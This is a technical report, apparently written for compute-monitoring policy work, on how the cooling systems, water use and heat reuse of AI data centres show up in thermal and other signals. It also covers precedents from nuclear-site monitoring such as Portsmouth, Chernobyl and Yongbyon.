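The vapour forms a visible plume only in some weather. Suppose a tower releases saturated air at 25 °C, with about 20 grams of vapour per kilogram of dry air, into winter air at 0 °C that contains 3 grams per kilogram. An equal mixture of the two is at about 12.5 °C and contains 11.5 grams, but air at that temperature can hold only about 9. The other 2.5 grams condense into a white plume of droplets. On a hot, dry afternoon the mixture stays well below saturation, so no plume forms. A plume is therefore good evidence that a tower is working, but the lack of one is little evidence that it is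 idle. Some towers also warm their exhaust with a dry coil to prevent plumes.

Water demand is a longer-lasting sign than a plume and is harder to avoid. A site that evaporates 3,500 cubic metres a day needs a large supply pipe, a well or regular access to surface water, and a utility or regulator will usually have a record of the supply. Closed loops remove this sign almost entirely. Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025) reports that the first fill for its Fairwater AI sites equals a year's use by 20 homes, and that the water should last at least six years. An American home uses roughly 400 cubic metres a year, so the fill is about 8,000 cubic metres. A 100 MW site that relied on evaporation would use that much in less than three days.

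### Warmer water and fewer compressors

Whether a site needs compressors depends on how warm its cooling water can be. In an older air-cooled data centre, water might enter the indoor coils at 7 °C and leave at 13 °C. On a 35 °C day, heat will not flow from that water into the air, so a compressor has to raise the heat to a higher temperature first. Cold plates transfer heat so well that the water can be much warmer. NVIDIA allows coolant to enter its Rubin generation of AI servers at up to 45 °C and says it leaves at about 55 °C. Coolant that warm can release its heat into 35 °C air without a compressor.

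The engineering society ASHRAE classifies liquid-cooled equipment by the warmest facility water it can accept. *Major Changes to ASHRAE’s Fifth Edition of Thermal Guidelines*, published by Upsite, which sells airflow products for data centres, lists the classes as W17, W27, W32, W40, W45 and W+, where the number is the limit in degrees Celsius. ASHRAE added W40 because manufacturers were designing systems for water at about 40 °C, partly so customers could use the waste heat. Few of these products could run consistently above 45 °C.

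These limits roughly determine when dry coolers are enough. If a dry cooler can bring water to within 7 K of the outdoor air, it can supply W17 equipment only when the air is below 10 °C. For W32 the threshold is 25 °C, and for W45 it is 38 °C. Many places rarely exceed 38 °C, though Phoenix often does in summer. Coolant leaves the heat exchanger in the coolant distribution unit 2 or 3 K warmer than the facility water supplied to it, so coolant at 45 °C requires facility water at about 42 °C.

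NVIDIA says its reference design needs chillers for perhaps 1% of the year in some climates, but this is a chip maker's description of what its product allows, not of how operators will run it. Uptime Institute's *Fewer operators cite sustainability as DLC driver* (2025) says that liquid cooling can deliver higher chip performance or cooling without chillers and water, but that these aims tend to conflict. An operator who wants the most computing from each chip may prefer colder water and keep the chillers running.

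Removing compressors lowers PUE. NVIDIA says that cooling has historically taken up to 40% of a data centre's electricity, but that is high for a present-day site. *Global Data Center Survey 2026* (Donnellan, Lawrence and colleagues, 2026) puts the average PUE at 1.52. Cooling usually accounts for 60–80% of the overhead, which at that average is about 20–27% of a site's total electricity. Donnellan, Lawrence and colleagues expect warm liquid cooling to lower the average over the longer term, but say that cooling with little or no use of compressors is not yet practical in every climate.

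PUE can also mislead in comparisons of liquid-cooled and air-cooled sites. Server fans count as IT equipment, so removing them reduces IT power, the denominator of the ratio. A liquid-cooled site can therefore report a higher PUE than an air-cooled one while using less electricity in total. A site without compressors is easier to analyse from outside because its heat output stays close to its IT power throughout the year. A site with chillers gives off noticeably more heat on a hot afternoon even if the computing load has not changed.

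It can be hard to tell from outside whether a site has compressors. Microsoft's *Inside the world's most powerful AI datacenter* (2025) describes Fairwater in Wisconsin as having the world's second-largest water-cooled chiller plant, with hot water flowing to outdoor "fins" where 172 fans, each 20 feet across, cool it. Lockwood, in online notes on the site, calls the equipment in the fins dry coolers. Epoch AI first took it for cooling towers and later called it air-cooled condensers. Each of these would imply a different electrical overhead, but the fans look the same from above whichever is correct, and any heat that indoor compressors add also leaves through the fins.

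### How common liquid cooling is

About a third of AI chips had liquid cooling in 2025, according to TrendForce's *Liquid Cooling Becomes Standard for High-End AI Infrastructure* (2026), up from 14% in the firm's earlier estimate for 2024. TrendForce projects 53% for 2026 and nearly 60% for 2027. DIGITIMES, another Taiwanese research firm, forecasts in *Containerized data center and liquid cooling development* that more than half of AI servers will use liquid cooling in 2026. These are probably shares of each year's new equipment, in which case the share among all working AI chips is lower.

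Liquid cooling is less common across the whole industry. In Uptime Institute's 2025 survey, 22% of operators used it somewhere in their data centres, and 75% used conventional room air cooling. Operators could choose several answers, and the survey counted a small trial the same as a gigawatt campus. Liquid cooling is most likely at the largest new AI sites. Racks of 130–140 kW are far beyond what conventional air cooling can handle, and the Rubin servers have no fans.

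An observer who knows that a site uses liquid cooling still can't tell which outdoor signs to expect. According to TrendForce, Google uses liquid cooling more widely than the other big cloud companies, in more than 80% of its AI servers. But its most common data-centre design relies heavily on evaporative towers, so many of its liquid-cooled chips are probably in buildings that consume a lot of water. Microsoft, by contrast, uses closed loops for more than 90% of Fairwater's capacity.

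### Whether liquid cooling hides a site or exposes it

Liquid cooling makes a building look slightly cooler from above because less hot air collects under the roof, but the effect is too small to make the site much harder to detect. Suppose the outdoor air is at 5 °C and a well-insulated roof lets through 0.3 watts per square metre for each kelvin of difference between the air below and above it. With 35 °C air beneath it, the roof lets through 9 watts per square metre. If its outer surface loses 10 watts per square metre for each kelvin it is above the outdoor temperature, it settles about 0.9 K above that temperature. Lowering the indoor temperature to 25 °C reduces this to 0.6 K. The 0.3 K change is far below HotSat-2's stated sensitivity, and ordinary differences between roofs would easily mask it in a Landsat image.

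Liquid cooling may not make the hall cooler. Nothing in a Rubin server depends on cool air, so NVIDIA describes the room temperature as flexible and warm summer air as acceptable. An operator could save money by letting the hall warm up. A roof loses its heat signature most clearly when a building that used to blow hot air out through rooftop fans switches to liquid cooling with a facility water loop. Those exhausts can then close, but the site needs outdoor coolers that it did not have before.

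The opposite claim is that liquid cooling exposes a site by concentrating its heat, and it does concentrate heat inside the building. At 10 kW per rack, 100 MW of IT equipment fills 10,000 racks, while at 140 kW it fills about 700. *DCBBS Blueprints for NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72*, a product page from the server maker Supermicro, lists systems at 227 kW per rack, which would reduce the number to about 440. The computing hall can shrink as a result, but the outdoor coolers can't, because they still have to reject 100 MW. A small building beside 50 large coolers doesn't look like a warehouse or an office, but a smaller hall is easier to fit inside an existing factory that already has cooling equipment.

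Warm water can also make the coolers hotter, especially in cold weather. Facility water returning at 52 °C can heat 35 °C air by at most 17 K. On a 5 °C night, the same water could heat the air by 30 K, and the coolers would need only half the airflow required for a 15 K rise. Fan power rises with roughly the cube of fan speed, so halving the airflow cuts it to about an eighth. Operators can therefore save electricity by slowing the fans, which leaves the coils and the metal around the fans much warmer than their surroundings. Some operators will instead use the cold air to run their chips cooler, and their equipment will show less contrast.

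The same relationship means that hiding the heat takes a lot of power. To halve the rise in air temperature from 15 K to 7.5 K, the operator has to double the airflow. With the same number of coolers, that takes about eight times the fan power, so fans that used 2 MW would use about 16 MW. Installing twice as many coolers and running them at the original speed would only double the fan power, but it would also double the amount of equipment visible in an ordinary photograph.

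At Fairwater, for example, the 172 fans have combined openings of about 5,000 square metres. If the surfaces visible there were 15 K warmer than their surroundings and spread evenly over four 100-metre Landsat pixels, each pixel would appear about 1.9 K warmer. The actual surface temperature could be quite different, and the Federation of American Scientists leaves thermal imaging of working chillers to future research.

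Based on the physics, liquid cooling seems more likely to expose a large site than to conceal it, at least if the site rejects its heat into dry air. The roofs of these sites never gave a strong heat signal, and liquid cooling moves the heat into outdoor equipment that an analyst can find in a photograph and then check with a thermal camera. Cooling towers are the main exception, because evaporation can keep them cool in summer, though this requires a large water supply. The table lists the signs to expect from each type of cooling, with quantities for 100 MW of heat.

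| Cooling type | Thermal signs | Visual signs | Water signs | Power signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside air through the building | Warm surfaces around exhaust openings | Wall openings and exhaust fans, but no separate coolers | None, or use on hot days only | Low cooling load |
| Air-cooled chillers | Warm coils, fan surrounds and compressor casings | About 50 boxes with many small fans | None | Up to about 25 MW extra on a hot day, much less in cold weather |
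| Dry coolers with warm water | Warm coils and fan surrounds, with the strongest contrast on cold nights if fans run slowly | About 50 units that resemble chillers | Almost none after the first fill | Fans and pumps only, with little seasonal change |
| Hybrid units with wet pads | Like dry coolers or chillers, but cooler when the pads are wet | Coolers with pads along the air intakes | Use in hot weather only | Lower hot-weather peak than the same unit without pads |
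| Cooling towers with indoor chillers | Often cooler than the air on hot, dry days and warmer in winter | About 15 cells with large fans, and a plume in cold or damp weather | Roughly 3,500 cubic metres a day | About 14 MW extra when the chillers run |
| Cold plates with liquid-to-air units | Same as the building's existing system | No change outdoors | Same as the existing system | Same as the existing system, apart from savings on server fans |

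## Waste heat sent to buildings, rivers and the sea

Some data centres send part of their heat to a heating network or a body of water instead of releasing all of it into the air on site. The outdoor coolers then release less heat, so a thermal image of the site shows less warmth than it otherwise would. With a heating network, this reduction also varies through the year with customers' demand for heat.

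### How a heating network takes the heat

District-heating networks carry hot water from central plants to buildings through insulated pipes and return the cooled water for reheating. They supply about half of Finland's heating market, according to Robertsén's *Sustainability in HPC, a look at LUMI*. LUMI is a supercomputer in Kajaani, Finland, run by the state-controlled company CSC.

Water leaves LUMI's computers at about 44 °C and passes through a heat exchanger, where it warms another stream of water without mixing with it. The water returning from the heating customers is at 58 °C, too hot to absorb heat directly from water at 44 °C, so LUMI uses three heat pumps to transfer the heat. A heat pump works like a chiller, except that the hot side is the useful one. LUMI's pumps deliver water at 80 °C, and a pipe about 200 metres long carries it to the customers' heat exchangers. *World-Class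 Sustainability with Heat Re-Use in LUMI EuroHPC Data Centre* (Kerttula and Heiskanen, 2024) also describes dry coolers with a capacity of about 10 MW, which take over when the network does not need the heat.

A heat pump delivers the heat it takes in plus the electricity it uses. Its coefficient of performance, or COP, is the heat delivered divided by that electricity:

$$Q_{\text{delivered}} = Q_{\text{source}} + W, \qquad \text{COP} = \frac{Q_{\text{delivered}}}{W}$$

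LUMI's heat pumps have a coefficient of performance (COP) of 4, so for every four units of heat delivered, three come from the computers and one from the pumps' electricity.

The usual measure of how much heat a site passes on is the energy reuse factor, or ERF:

$$\text{ERF} = \frac{\text{energy delivered for reuse outside the data centre}}{\text{total facility energy}}$$

LUMI delivered 26.7 GWh of heat in 2023, for an ERF of 0.57. Robertsén gives 0.84 for the best month. The annual ERF implies that the facility used about 47 GWh, including about 6.7 GWh for the heat pumps. The delivered heat includes the pumps' electricity, so only about 20 GWh came from the other equipment, or half of the 40 GWh it used. If a utility owned the pumps, their electricity would be excluded from both the numerator and the denominator, and LUMI's ERF would be about 0.5 with no change in operation.

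### A year at a 100 MW site

Suppose a site gives off 100 MW of heat all year, and its heating customers take 80 MW in winter and 10 MW in summer. These illustrative figures leave out heat pumps.

| Season | Months | Heat to customers (MW) | Heat left to reject on site (MW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winter | 4 | 80 | 20 |
| Spring and autumn | 4 | 45 | 55 |
| Summer | 4 | 10 | 90 |

The customers take 45 MW on average, so the ERF is 0.45. The coolers have to remove four and a half times as much heat in summer as in winter, while the computers do the same work. If each 10 MW requires 500 square metres of cooler surface 15 K warmer than its surroundings, as assumed earlier, a Landsat pixel containing all the coolers would appear 1.5 K warmer in winter and almost 7 K warmer in summer. An analyst who didn't know about the heating contract could conclude that the site had been nearly idle in January.

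Reuse also removes heat on cold winter nights, when dry coolers would otherwise be easiest to see. It does much less to hide the equipment. A network can break down or close for repairs, so the operator still needs all of the about 50 dry coolers, even if 10 could handle the winter load.

Heat pumps change how much heat is left for the site's coolers. At a COP of 4, delivering 80 MW takes only 60 MW of heat from the site, so the coolers must reject 40 MW in winter instead of 20 MW, and 92.5 MW in summer. If the pumps run on the site's own electricity supply, its draw rises to 120 MW in winter and 102.5 MW in summer. The site then takes the most power from the grid in the months when its coolers appear least active. If 80 MW is instead the heat that the pumps take from the site, the coolers still reject 20 MW in winter and the customers receive about 107 MW.

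*Waste heat recovery from data centres*, from the International Renewable Energy Agency (IRENA), suggests storing summer heat for winter, which could be done with hot water. In the example, holding the site's deliveries at 45 MW all year would mean storing 35 MW for four months, or about 100 GWh. That is more than 120 times the capacity of the 20,000-cubic-metre store that the energy company Fortum has built near Helsinki. Stores the size of Fortum's shift heat by hours, so a single thermal image may still be taken when a site is sending out more or less heat than its customers are using.

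The seasonal swing shrinks if the site is small compared with the network. PlanEnergi's *Projektforslag for udnyttelse af overskudsvarme fra datacenter* (2026), a Danish project proposal, covers a data centre in Albertslund, near Copenhagen, with about half a megawatt of surplus heat. The heat pump is meant to run all year, partly because it also cools the computers. The Copenhagen region's network received 8.8 million MWh of heat in 2025, an average of about 1,000 MW. A 10 MW site would supply about 1% of that and might be able to deliver all its heat even in July. Its backup coolers could then stay cold for most of the year.

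The heat is also hard to detect where it is delivered. It replaces heat that another plant would have supplied, so the customers' buildings are no warmer than before, though a boiler plant elsewhere in town may run less. The pipes can be easier to notice, at least during construction. If the network's water warms by 25 K, carrying 80 MW requires a flow of about 0.8 cubic metres per second, which needs a supply pipe and a return pipe, each roughly 60 cm across.

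### Four projects in Finland and Denmark

Most public figures for heat reuse come from companies with a stake in the projects. The table's figures come from Fortum (2026), which will buy Microsoft's heat; CapMan (2026), whose fund owns the Hamina utility; Ramboll's *Meta*, by the engineers of the Odense plant; and LUMI's operator. Others are from heise online's *Google finds customers for waste heat from a data center* and *Special Collection 2/2025* (2025) from Hot Cool, a district-heating magazine.

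| Data centre | Heat-pump output | Temperatures | Share of site's heat reused | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, Espoo and Kirkkonummi | Up to 180 MW from data-centre heat | Not given | About 75% expected | Heat plants opened by May 2026; Microsoft's heat due in phases from 2027 |
| Google, Hamina | 5 MW planned | Not given | Not given | First heat in late 2025; inaugurated in May 2026 |
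| Meta, Odense | About 45 MW | 27 °C raised to 70–75 °C | Not given | Ready since late 2019, with later expansion |
| LUMI, Kajaani | 9 MW | 44 °C raised to 80 °C | ERF of 0.57 in 2023 | Heat from a second CSC data centre due after it opens in late 2027 |

Fortum's plants already heat homes without any heat from Microsoft, using electric boilers and 40 heat pumps that take heat from the outside air. The pumps move large volumes of air and cool it, so a thermal image could show cold fans where an analyst expected hot ones. Hot water flowing from the site is also not evidence that the data centre is working. Once Microsoft's heat arrives, Fortum expects it to cover about 40% of the area's yearly demand of 2 TWh. That share averages 91 MW. Fortum expects to use only about three-quarters of the data centres' waste heat over a year, because demand is very low in summer.

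In Hamina, the project will eventually meet 70–75% of the town's district heating demand, but that figure doesn't show how much of Google's heat the town takes. Site Selection's *How Google Warms Up a Finnish Town* reports a $1 billion expansion of the data centre, so its total heat is almost certainly many times the 5 MW that the planned heat pumps can deliver. Even a project that heats most of a small town may therefore barely change the site's signature.

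Ramboll expects the Odense plant to recover 215,000 MWh of heat, presumably each year. At its full output of 45 MW, the plant would take about 4,800 hours, or 55% of a year, to deliver that much. The output includes the electricity used by the heat pumps, so the computers supply less than 45 MW. In 2025, Hot Cool was still describing what the system would provide once fully operational.

LUMI's operators have found it hard to match the heat pumps to the computers. GPU load swings with users' work, and with only three pumps, starting or stopping one is a large step. Robertsén suggests that it may be more efficient to release some heat through the dry coolers than to start another pump. A cooler at LUMI could therefore warm up when the computing load had hardly changed. The local utility, Loiste Lämpö, is taking over this task with a heat-pump plant that its supplier, Caverion, puts at more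 than 30 MW. CSC's next data centre will send its heat there too, according to LUMI's *CSC and Loiste advance utilisation of data center excess heat in Kajaani*. A plant that combines several heat sources can smooth out their swings, which helps the network but makes the plant's total output a poor guide to any one data centre.

### Heat discharged into water

Google's Hamina site cools its computers with seawater from the Gulf of Finland, according to Site Selection. Many coastal power stations use the same once-through method, in which they draw in water, warm it and return it. Removing 100 MW of heat with a 10 K temperature rise takes 2.4 cubic metres of water per second, the same flow as in a closed loop.

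The returned water forms a thermal plume, a body of warmer water. Warm water is lighter than cold water of the same saltiness, so the plume tends to rise and spread across the surface. It cools mainly by mixing. When one part of discharge that is 10 K warmer than the surrounding water mixes with nine parts of that water, the mixture is 1 K warmer. Once fully mixed, 100 MW of heat would warm a river carrying 100 cubic metres per second by only 0.24 K, and a river with a tenth of that flow by 2.4 K.

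A plume that stays at the surface may be easier to detect than the same heat released through dry coolers. The heat eventually leaves the water, mostly into the air. In a moderate breeze, a water surface typically loses about 40 watts per square metre for each kelvin above its normal temperature. At that rate, 100 MW can keep 2.5 square kilometres, or about 250 Landsat pixels, 1 K warmer. Under the assumption used for the seasonal example, dry coolers rejecting 100 MW would show 5,000 square metres of surface warmed by 15 K, equivalent to 0.075 square kilometres warmed by 1 K. The plume's signal, measured as temperature rise times area, is more than 30 times larger. Water is also more uniform than land, where varied materials make images harder to interpret.

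Satellites have recorded such plumes at power stations for decades. In the late 1990s, researchers studied the Daya Bay nuclear power station in southern China using weather-satellite images with pixels 1.1 km wide. In winter the plume was about 1.5 °C warmer than the rest of the bay and stayed within a few kilometres of the station. In summer it was about 1 °C warmer but stretched 8 to 10 km along the coast, because the water mixed less with the layers below. The station generated 1,800 MW of electricity and discharged about twice that as heat. A 100 MW data centre would release roughly a thirty-fifth as much heat, so its plume might fill only a couple of those pixels. Landsat's smaller pixels would show it more clearly. Tides, sun-warmed shallows and river mouths also create warm patches, and a faint plume could be mistaken for one of them.

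Releasing warm water at depth can hide it from a thermal sensor, which detects only the top fraction of a millimetre of water. Some Norwegian data centres take cooling water from deep in a fjord. Green Mountain's site near Stavanger draws it from about 100 metres down, where it stays near 8 °C. Warmed by 10 K, that water would reach 18 °C, close to the fjord's surface temperature on a warm summer day. The discharge would show little contrast then, but it would stand out in winter unless the operator released it at depth. A deep discharge mixes with cold water as it rises, and it may stop rising beneath a lighter layer of fresher water.

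An undersea data centre puts the computers in a sealed vessel on the seabed and passes their heat to the water around it. Microsoft ran one off Orkney from 2018 to 2020, with 864 servers and a capacity of about a quarter of a megawatt. In 2025 Chinese media reported that Highlander had completed the first 2.3 MW of a planned 24 MW wind-powered undersea site off Shanghai. If the heat from 24 MW mixed into a current that carried 500 cubic metres of seawater per second past the site, the water would warm by about 0.01 K, less than the noise of Landsat 9's better thermal band. Heat from 100 MW would warm it by about 0.05 K. Surface thermal images are therefore unlikely to reveal an undersea site in moving water, although the site would still need a power supply, data cables and ships to install it. The full Shanghai project could power about 24,000 H100-equivalents, which is small compared with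 the largest sites on land.

### Records of reused heat

An operator that sells or gives away heat needs a customer, and the arrangement leaves records. A heat meter measures the flow of water and the difference between its outgoing and returning temperatures, then calculates the heat delivered. Frequent readings give this directly in megawatts, which a thermal image cannot. An analyst can subtract any heat-pump electricity to get a minimum for the site's heat output, since the readings exclude heat rejected by the coolers.

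Supply contracts and pipe permits may contain other useful details. The Albertslund proposal gives the data centre's street address and owner, its cooling load of 0.4–0.6 MW, the water temperatures and the route of a 185-metre pipe. It also explains who will own the equipment and how the parties will set the heat price. The municipality has to approve the project, and the power-grid company and the regional heat supplier can comment. This site is far too small for Landsat to detect, but anyone can read the proposal. Heat-network statistics could reveal a larger site. Data centres supplied only 990 MWh of the Copenhagen region's heat in 2025, and a 10 MW site that delivered all its heat would add nearly 90 times as much.

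Tax offices may hold records too. Kerttula and Heiskanen describe Finnish rules under which data centres could pay €6.30 per MWh in electricity tax instead of €22.53. To qualify, data centres with an average IT load below 10 MW had to meet a limit on either PUE or energy reuse effectiveness, which is a site's total energy use minus the energy it passes on for reuse, divided by its IT energy use.

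Reporting under the EU's Energy Efficiency Directive is broader but less open. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1364* (2024) applies to data centres with at least 500 kW of installed IT power. By 15 May each year, operators must report the previous calendar year's total energy use to a European database, along with details such as the site's owner, municipality and floor area. EUDCA's *Energy Efficiency Directive* lists reused waste heat among the required figures and the energy reuse factor (ERF) among the four indicators that the Commission calculates from them. An official can use total energy and reused heat to estimate roughly how much heat a site rejected over the year. The annual figures do not show when the site rejected that heat, and heat from early January may not be reported until more than 16 months later.

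Member states can see the figures for every reporting site on their territory, and the European Commission can see them for all sites. Both must keep individual sites' figures confidential. The public can see national and EU totals on a Commission dashboard. A revised draft of July 2026 would make some site-level information public. Linklaters' *Sustainability labelling for European data centres* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes a public label for each data centre, with the first due by 15 August 2027. The label would grade PUE and water use and show whether the site is ready for heat reuse, which is less informative than how much heat it delivers. Data centres that support defence and civil protection would be exempt. The draft still needed approval from member states and the European Parliament.

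Germany's Energy Efficiency Act of 2023 required heat reuse as well as reporting. According to Greenpeace, new data centres had to reach an ERF of 10% from 2026, rising to 15% in 2027 and 20% in 2028. The act also created a public platform on which larger companies list their waste heat by site. The government began to rewrite the act in 2026, and dena (2026), the German Energy Agency, reported in April that officials were still discussing the rules on data-centre heat. The data-centre industry association GDA describes a draft requirement for sites of 1 MW or more to analyse the costs and benefits of heat use when planning or substantially modernising. Table.Media's *Synopse Gesetz zur Beschleunigung der Umsetzung der Energieeffizienzrichtlinie* (2026) compares the April draft with the existing law and lists the information duty and the data-centre register as unchanged. The Bundesregierung's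 *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Beschleunigung der Umsetzung der Energieeffizienzrichtlinie* (2026), the bill that followed, went to the upper house as urgent, with comments due by 6 August. Reporting duties therefore looked more secure during the drafting than the obligation to deliver heat.

A host government can more than make up for a weaker thermal signature with these records, because its officials can ask the utility for meter readings and compare them with the site's electricity use. A foreign government or an international inspectorate can do this only if the host grants access. Otherwise it has to rely on published files like Albertslund's or on national totals that do not identify a site. A compute-monitoring regime could require owners to declare heat-meter data. That would help inspectors check whether a known site is running, especially in winter, when its coolers may be nearly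 cold.

The records are less useful for finding undeclared facilities. An owner who wants to avoid attention can release the heat on site without involving a utility. Connecting to a heating network involves the utility, its contractors and usually a local authority. Any of them might reveal that the site exists, though they may not know what the computers are doing. A government that wants to hide a site and also controls the heating company can conceal both the heat and the paperwork.

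## Precedents from reactors, enrichment plants and cryptocurrency mines

Intelligence agencies and arms-control researchers studied secret industrial sites by their heat and electricity use decades before AI data centres existed. Most of these sites made material for nuclear weapons. More recently, police and electricity companies have used similar methods to find illegal cryptocurrency mines. The published cases make detection look easier than it is, because undetected sites go unreported, and in most of the nuclear cases the observers already knew where to look.

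### Hot roofs at a uranium plant

Natural uranium contains about 0.7% uranium-235, while weapon-grade uranium contains about 90%. The first large enrichment plants raised the uranium-235 share by gaseous diffusion. Compressors push a uranium gas through porous barriers that the lighter isotope crosses slightly more easily, and the plant repeats the step hundreds or thousands of times. Compressing the gas turns more than 90% of the electricity into heat. In *Using Commercial Imaging Satellites to Detect the Operation of Plutonium-Production Reactors*, Zhang and von Hippel (2000) examined whether civilian satellites could confirm that diffusion plants and reactors had shut down under a proposed ban on producing fissile material for weapons.

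One clear example is the Portsmouth uranium enrichment plant in Ohio, which typically drew about 1,000 MW, as much as some of today's largest AI sites. The uranium hexafluoride gas had to stay hot so that it would not condense, and hot air from around the compressors collected under the roofs of three enormous buildings. In a Landsat image from March 1994, all three roofs are much warmer than the land around them.

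Bernstein (2001), in *Monitoring Large Enrichment Plants Using Thermal Imagery from Commercial Satellites*, compared roof temperatures at the Portsmouth enrichment plant with the plant's own records. Of about 200 archived images from a ten-year period, 50 were usable, and he analysed two. On a windy day in February 1991, the roofs were 11 to 12 °C warmer than the scene average. On a calm day in March 1994, they were 18 to 22 °C warmer. Between those dates, the plant had shut down 85–90% of the enrichment stages in one building. That building's roof was 0.6 °C cooler than the warmest of the three roofs in 1991 and 4 °C cooler in 1994.

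The change is in the right direction, but even with the plant's records to check against, Bernstein could not be sure that the satellite had detected the near-shutdown of an 11-hectare building. The supplier's image processing could account for about 2 °C of the change, and a small difference in how the roofs' emissivity had aged could account for about another 2 °C. He also had no image of the whole plant switched off, and he estimated that sunlight alone could warm the roofs by 10 to 15 °C. Zhang and von Hippel suggest comparing images from still and windy days, because wind reduces a real temperature difference but does not change an apparent one caused by emissivity.

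A smaller diffusion plant at Lanzhou, in China, was harder to assess. Zhang and von Hippel estimated that it drew 86 MW at its final capacity. Its main building was about 60 metres wide, half the width of a Landsat pixel at the time, and it did not show up in a thermal image from February 1989. China had stopped making weapon-grade uranium there in 1987, so the plant may have been off, or running without warming the pixels enough to show up. An ordinary photograph from February 2000 showed no vapour above the plant's 16 cooling-tower cells, so the two researchers concluded that the plant was not operating.

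The Portsmouth enrichment plant is a poor guide to how a data centre of the same power would look in thermal images. Bernstein assumed that the air below the plant's ceilings was 60 °C, and the plant vented much of its heat through the roof. A data centre keeps its halls far cooler and sends most of its heat to separate equipment, so an analyst who expected a hot roof could wrongly conclude that a working site was idle.

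### Reactors and the water that cools them

Many reactors release their heat into a lake or river, where a thermal satellite can detect it more easily. Landsat recorded the surface temperature of Chernobyl's cooling pond on 22 April 1986, when the reactors were running normally, and again on 8 May, after the accident had stopped them. The two images show the same water with and without the reactors' heat, and there is no doubt about when the site was operating.

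An observer cannot tell from a warm plume what a reactor is making. In August 1987, Landsat recorded water up to 10 °C warmer than the rest of Lake Kyzyltash, beside the Soviet plutonium complex at Ozersk. All five plutonium reactors there had reportedly closed by the end of 1990, yet in May 1993 the plume was larger and up to 15 °C warmer than the lake. Zhang and von Hippel presume that it came from reactors making tritium, a different weapons material.

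The Soviet Union put three plutonium reactors underground at Krasnoyarsk-26 in Siberia. This hid the reactors from aerial photography, but their heat still went into the Yenisei river. Zhang and von Hippel calculated whether the river could have diluted that heat enough to hide it from ASTER, a satellite instrument that could distinguish temperature differences of 0.2 °C. If cooling water leaves a reactor 15 °C warmer than the river, each gigawatt of heat requires 16 cubic metres of cooling water per second. That water would have to mix into a flow of about 1,200 cubic metres per second to reduce the temperature rise to 0.2 °C. The three reactors produced up to a combined 6 GW of heat, so diluting it to that level would have required a flow of about 7,200 cubic metres per second.

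Zhang and von Hippel put the river's flow at "at least some thousands" of cubic metres per second and conclude that perfect mixing might have concealed the reactors. That seems generous, because 6 GW would warm a flow of 3,000 cubic metres per second, close to the river's average there, by about 0.5 °C. The reactors could have escaped detection only at high water or reduced power. The calculation describes what an operator could do with a long perforated pipe on the riverbed and is not evidence that Soviet engineers tried it.

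The same flow would warm by only 0.13 °C if it cooled a 1,600 MW data centre, which would make the data centre harder to detect. A 30 MW reactor, which could make roughly one bomb's worth of plutonium a year, would need only 36 cubic metres of water per second to stay below ASTER's limit, and many rivers carry more than that.

### Yongbyon, watched from above

North Korea's Yongbyon nuclear complex has had no international inspectors since 2009, so outside analysts rely heavily on satellite images. Its older reactor can generate about 5 MW of electricity and gives off roughly 20 to 25 MW of heat, about as much as a data centre with 20,000 H100-equivalents. In late 2021, ordinary images already showed water flowing from the reactor. Analysts at CSIS, a research institute in Washington, used thermal images to establish that the water was warm, which meant the reactor was running. CSIS's *Thermal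 Imagery Analysis of Continued Activity at Yongbyon* describes a semicircle of open water around the discharge pipe in early 2022, when the rest of the river was frozen.

The site also has a newer light-water reactor, which discharges into the same river. Landsat images from December 2022 and December 2023 show warmer water downstream, but CSIS could not tell from them which reactor was responsible. SatVu's *Use case* presents sharper images from HotSat-1, which show little heat on 28 October 2023 but clear signals at both reactors on 23 November and 6 December. Stanford HAI's *Thermal Satellite Imagery for the Detection and Monitoring of Nuclear Weapons* (2024) describes a trial over the same period in which students and faculty also used SatVu's images and concluded that a previously dormant North Korean reactor was likely to be operating.

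Experts agreed that warm water was leaving North Korea's new reactor but disagreed about what it meant. AFP's *New North Korean nuclear reactor appears to be operational* (2023) reports that the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) took it as a sign that the reactor had reached criticality, a self-sustaining nuclear reaction. *North Korea's Pursuit of an ELWR* (2024), from the monitoring group 38 North, reports another sign of activity, heat at the reactor's electrical switchyard. But the flow of water kept stopping and starting. 38 North's *Yongbyon Nuclear Scientific Research Center* (2024) explains this as testing, in which engineers run the system at its normal temperature and pressure without a nuclear reaction, fix whatever fails and start again. The flow stopped again in August 2024 and resumed only in mid-November, and 38 North was still describing it as testing in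 January 2025.

Data centres raise the same difficulty because they can draw power and reject heat without doing any computing. Before the chips arrive, contractors often test the power and cooling systems with load banks, which are large electric heaters.

Daily NK's *Mystery at Yongbyon* reports that the older reactor's building has shown no surface heat since a renovation in summer 2025, and has sometimes appeared colder than the river. The outlet thinks North Korea probably covered the walls and roof with thermal cladding. Insulation could explain the missing heat, but bare metal would also explain the very low readings, because it reflects the cold sky. In either case, the reactor still has to release its heat. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Imagery Update of Activities at North Korea's Yongbyon Site* (2025) describes hot water leaving the cooling system on 5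 December 2025, with steam rising beside the turbine building.

No outsider has been able to compare these conclusions with the reactor's operating records. The groups' agreement is weaker confirmation than an inspection would be, because they mostly observe the same water from above.

### A power grid in a magazine photograph

Electricity consumption can reveal more about an enrichment plant than a thermal image can, because a diffusion plant's output is proportional to the power it uses. In 1958, the CIA knew or suspected where three Soviet atomic sites were in the Urals but did not know how much electricity reached them. Lowenhaupt's *The Decryption of a Picture* describes how his colleague Charles Reeves worked this out from a photograph in the Soviet magazine *Ogonëk*. The photograph showed the Urals power grid's control room, where a wall-sized board displayed the power stations, substations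 and lines. Censors had covered the names and meters.

Reeves had controlled Boston's electricity supply from a similar room. He recognised one part of the board as a hydroelectric station near Perm, because a Soviet trade journal had printed a diagram of its line connections. Using Soviet press descriptions of the power lines, he traced the connections from there to a substation near Sverdlovsk, and then to other stations. He identified some of these by counting generator symbols. British engineers had visited two of the stations and counted five generators at one and eight at the other, which matched the board. Several large substations served no city, and he inferred that they fed the atomic sites.

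Reeves filled the gaps with other sources. A book celebrating 40 years of electricity in the Urals said that a new line from Nizhnyaya Tura "to Sverdlovsk" was 102 miles long. He measured that distance on a map and reached Verkh Neyvinsk, the site of a diffusion plant. Photographs from reconnaissance balloons showed the paths that builders had cut through the forest for other lines. Reeves estimated that he used 103 Soviet publications, 11 reports from returning prisoners of war and about 25 local photographs. He took about five months to interpret the picture and its implications.

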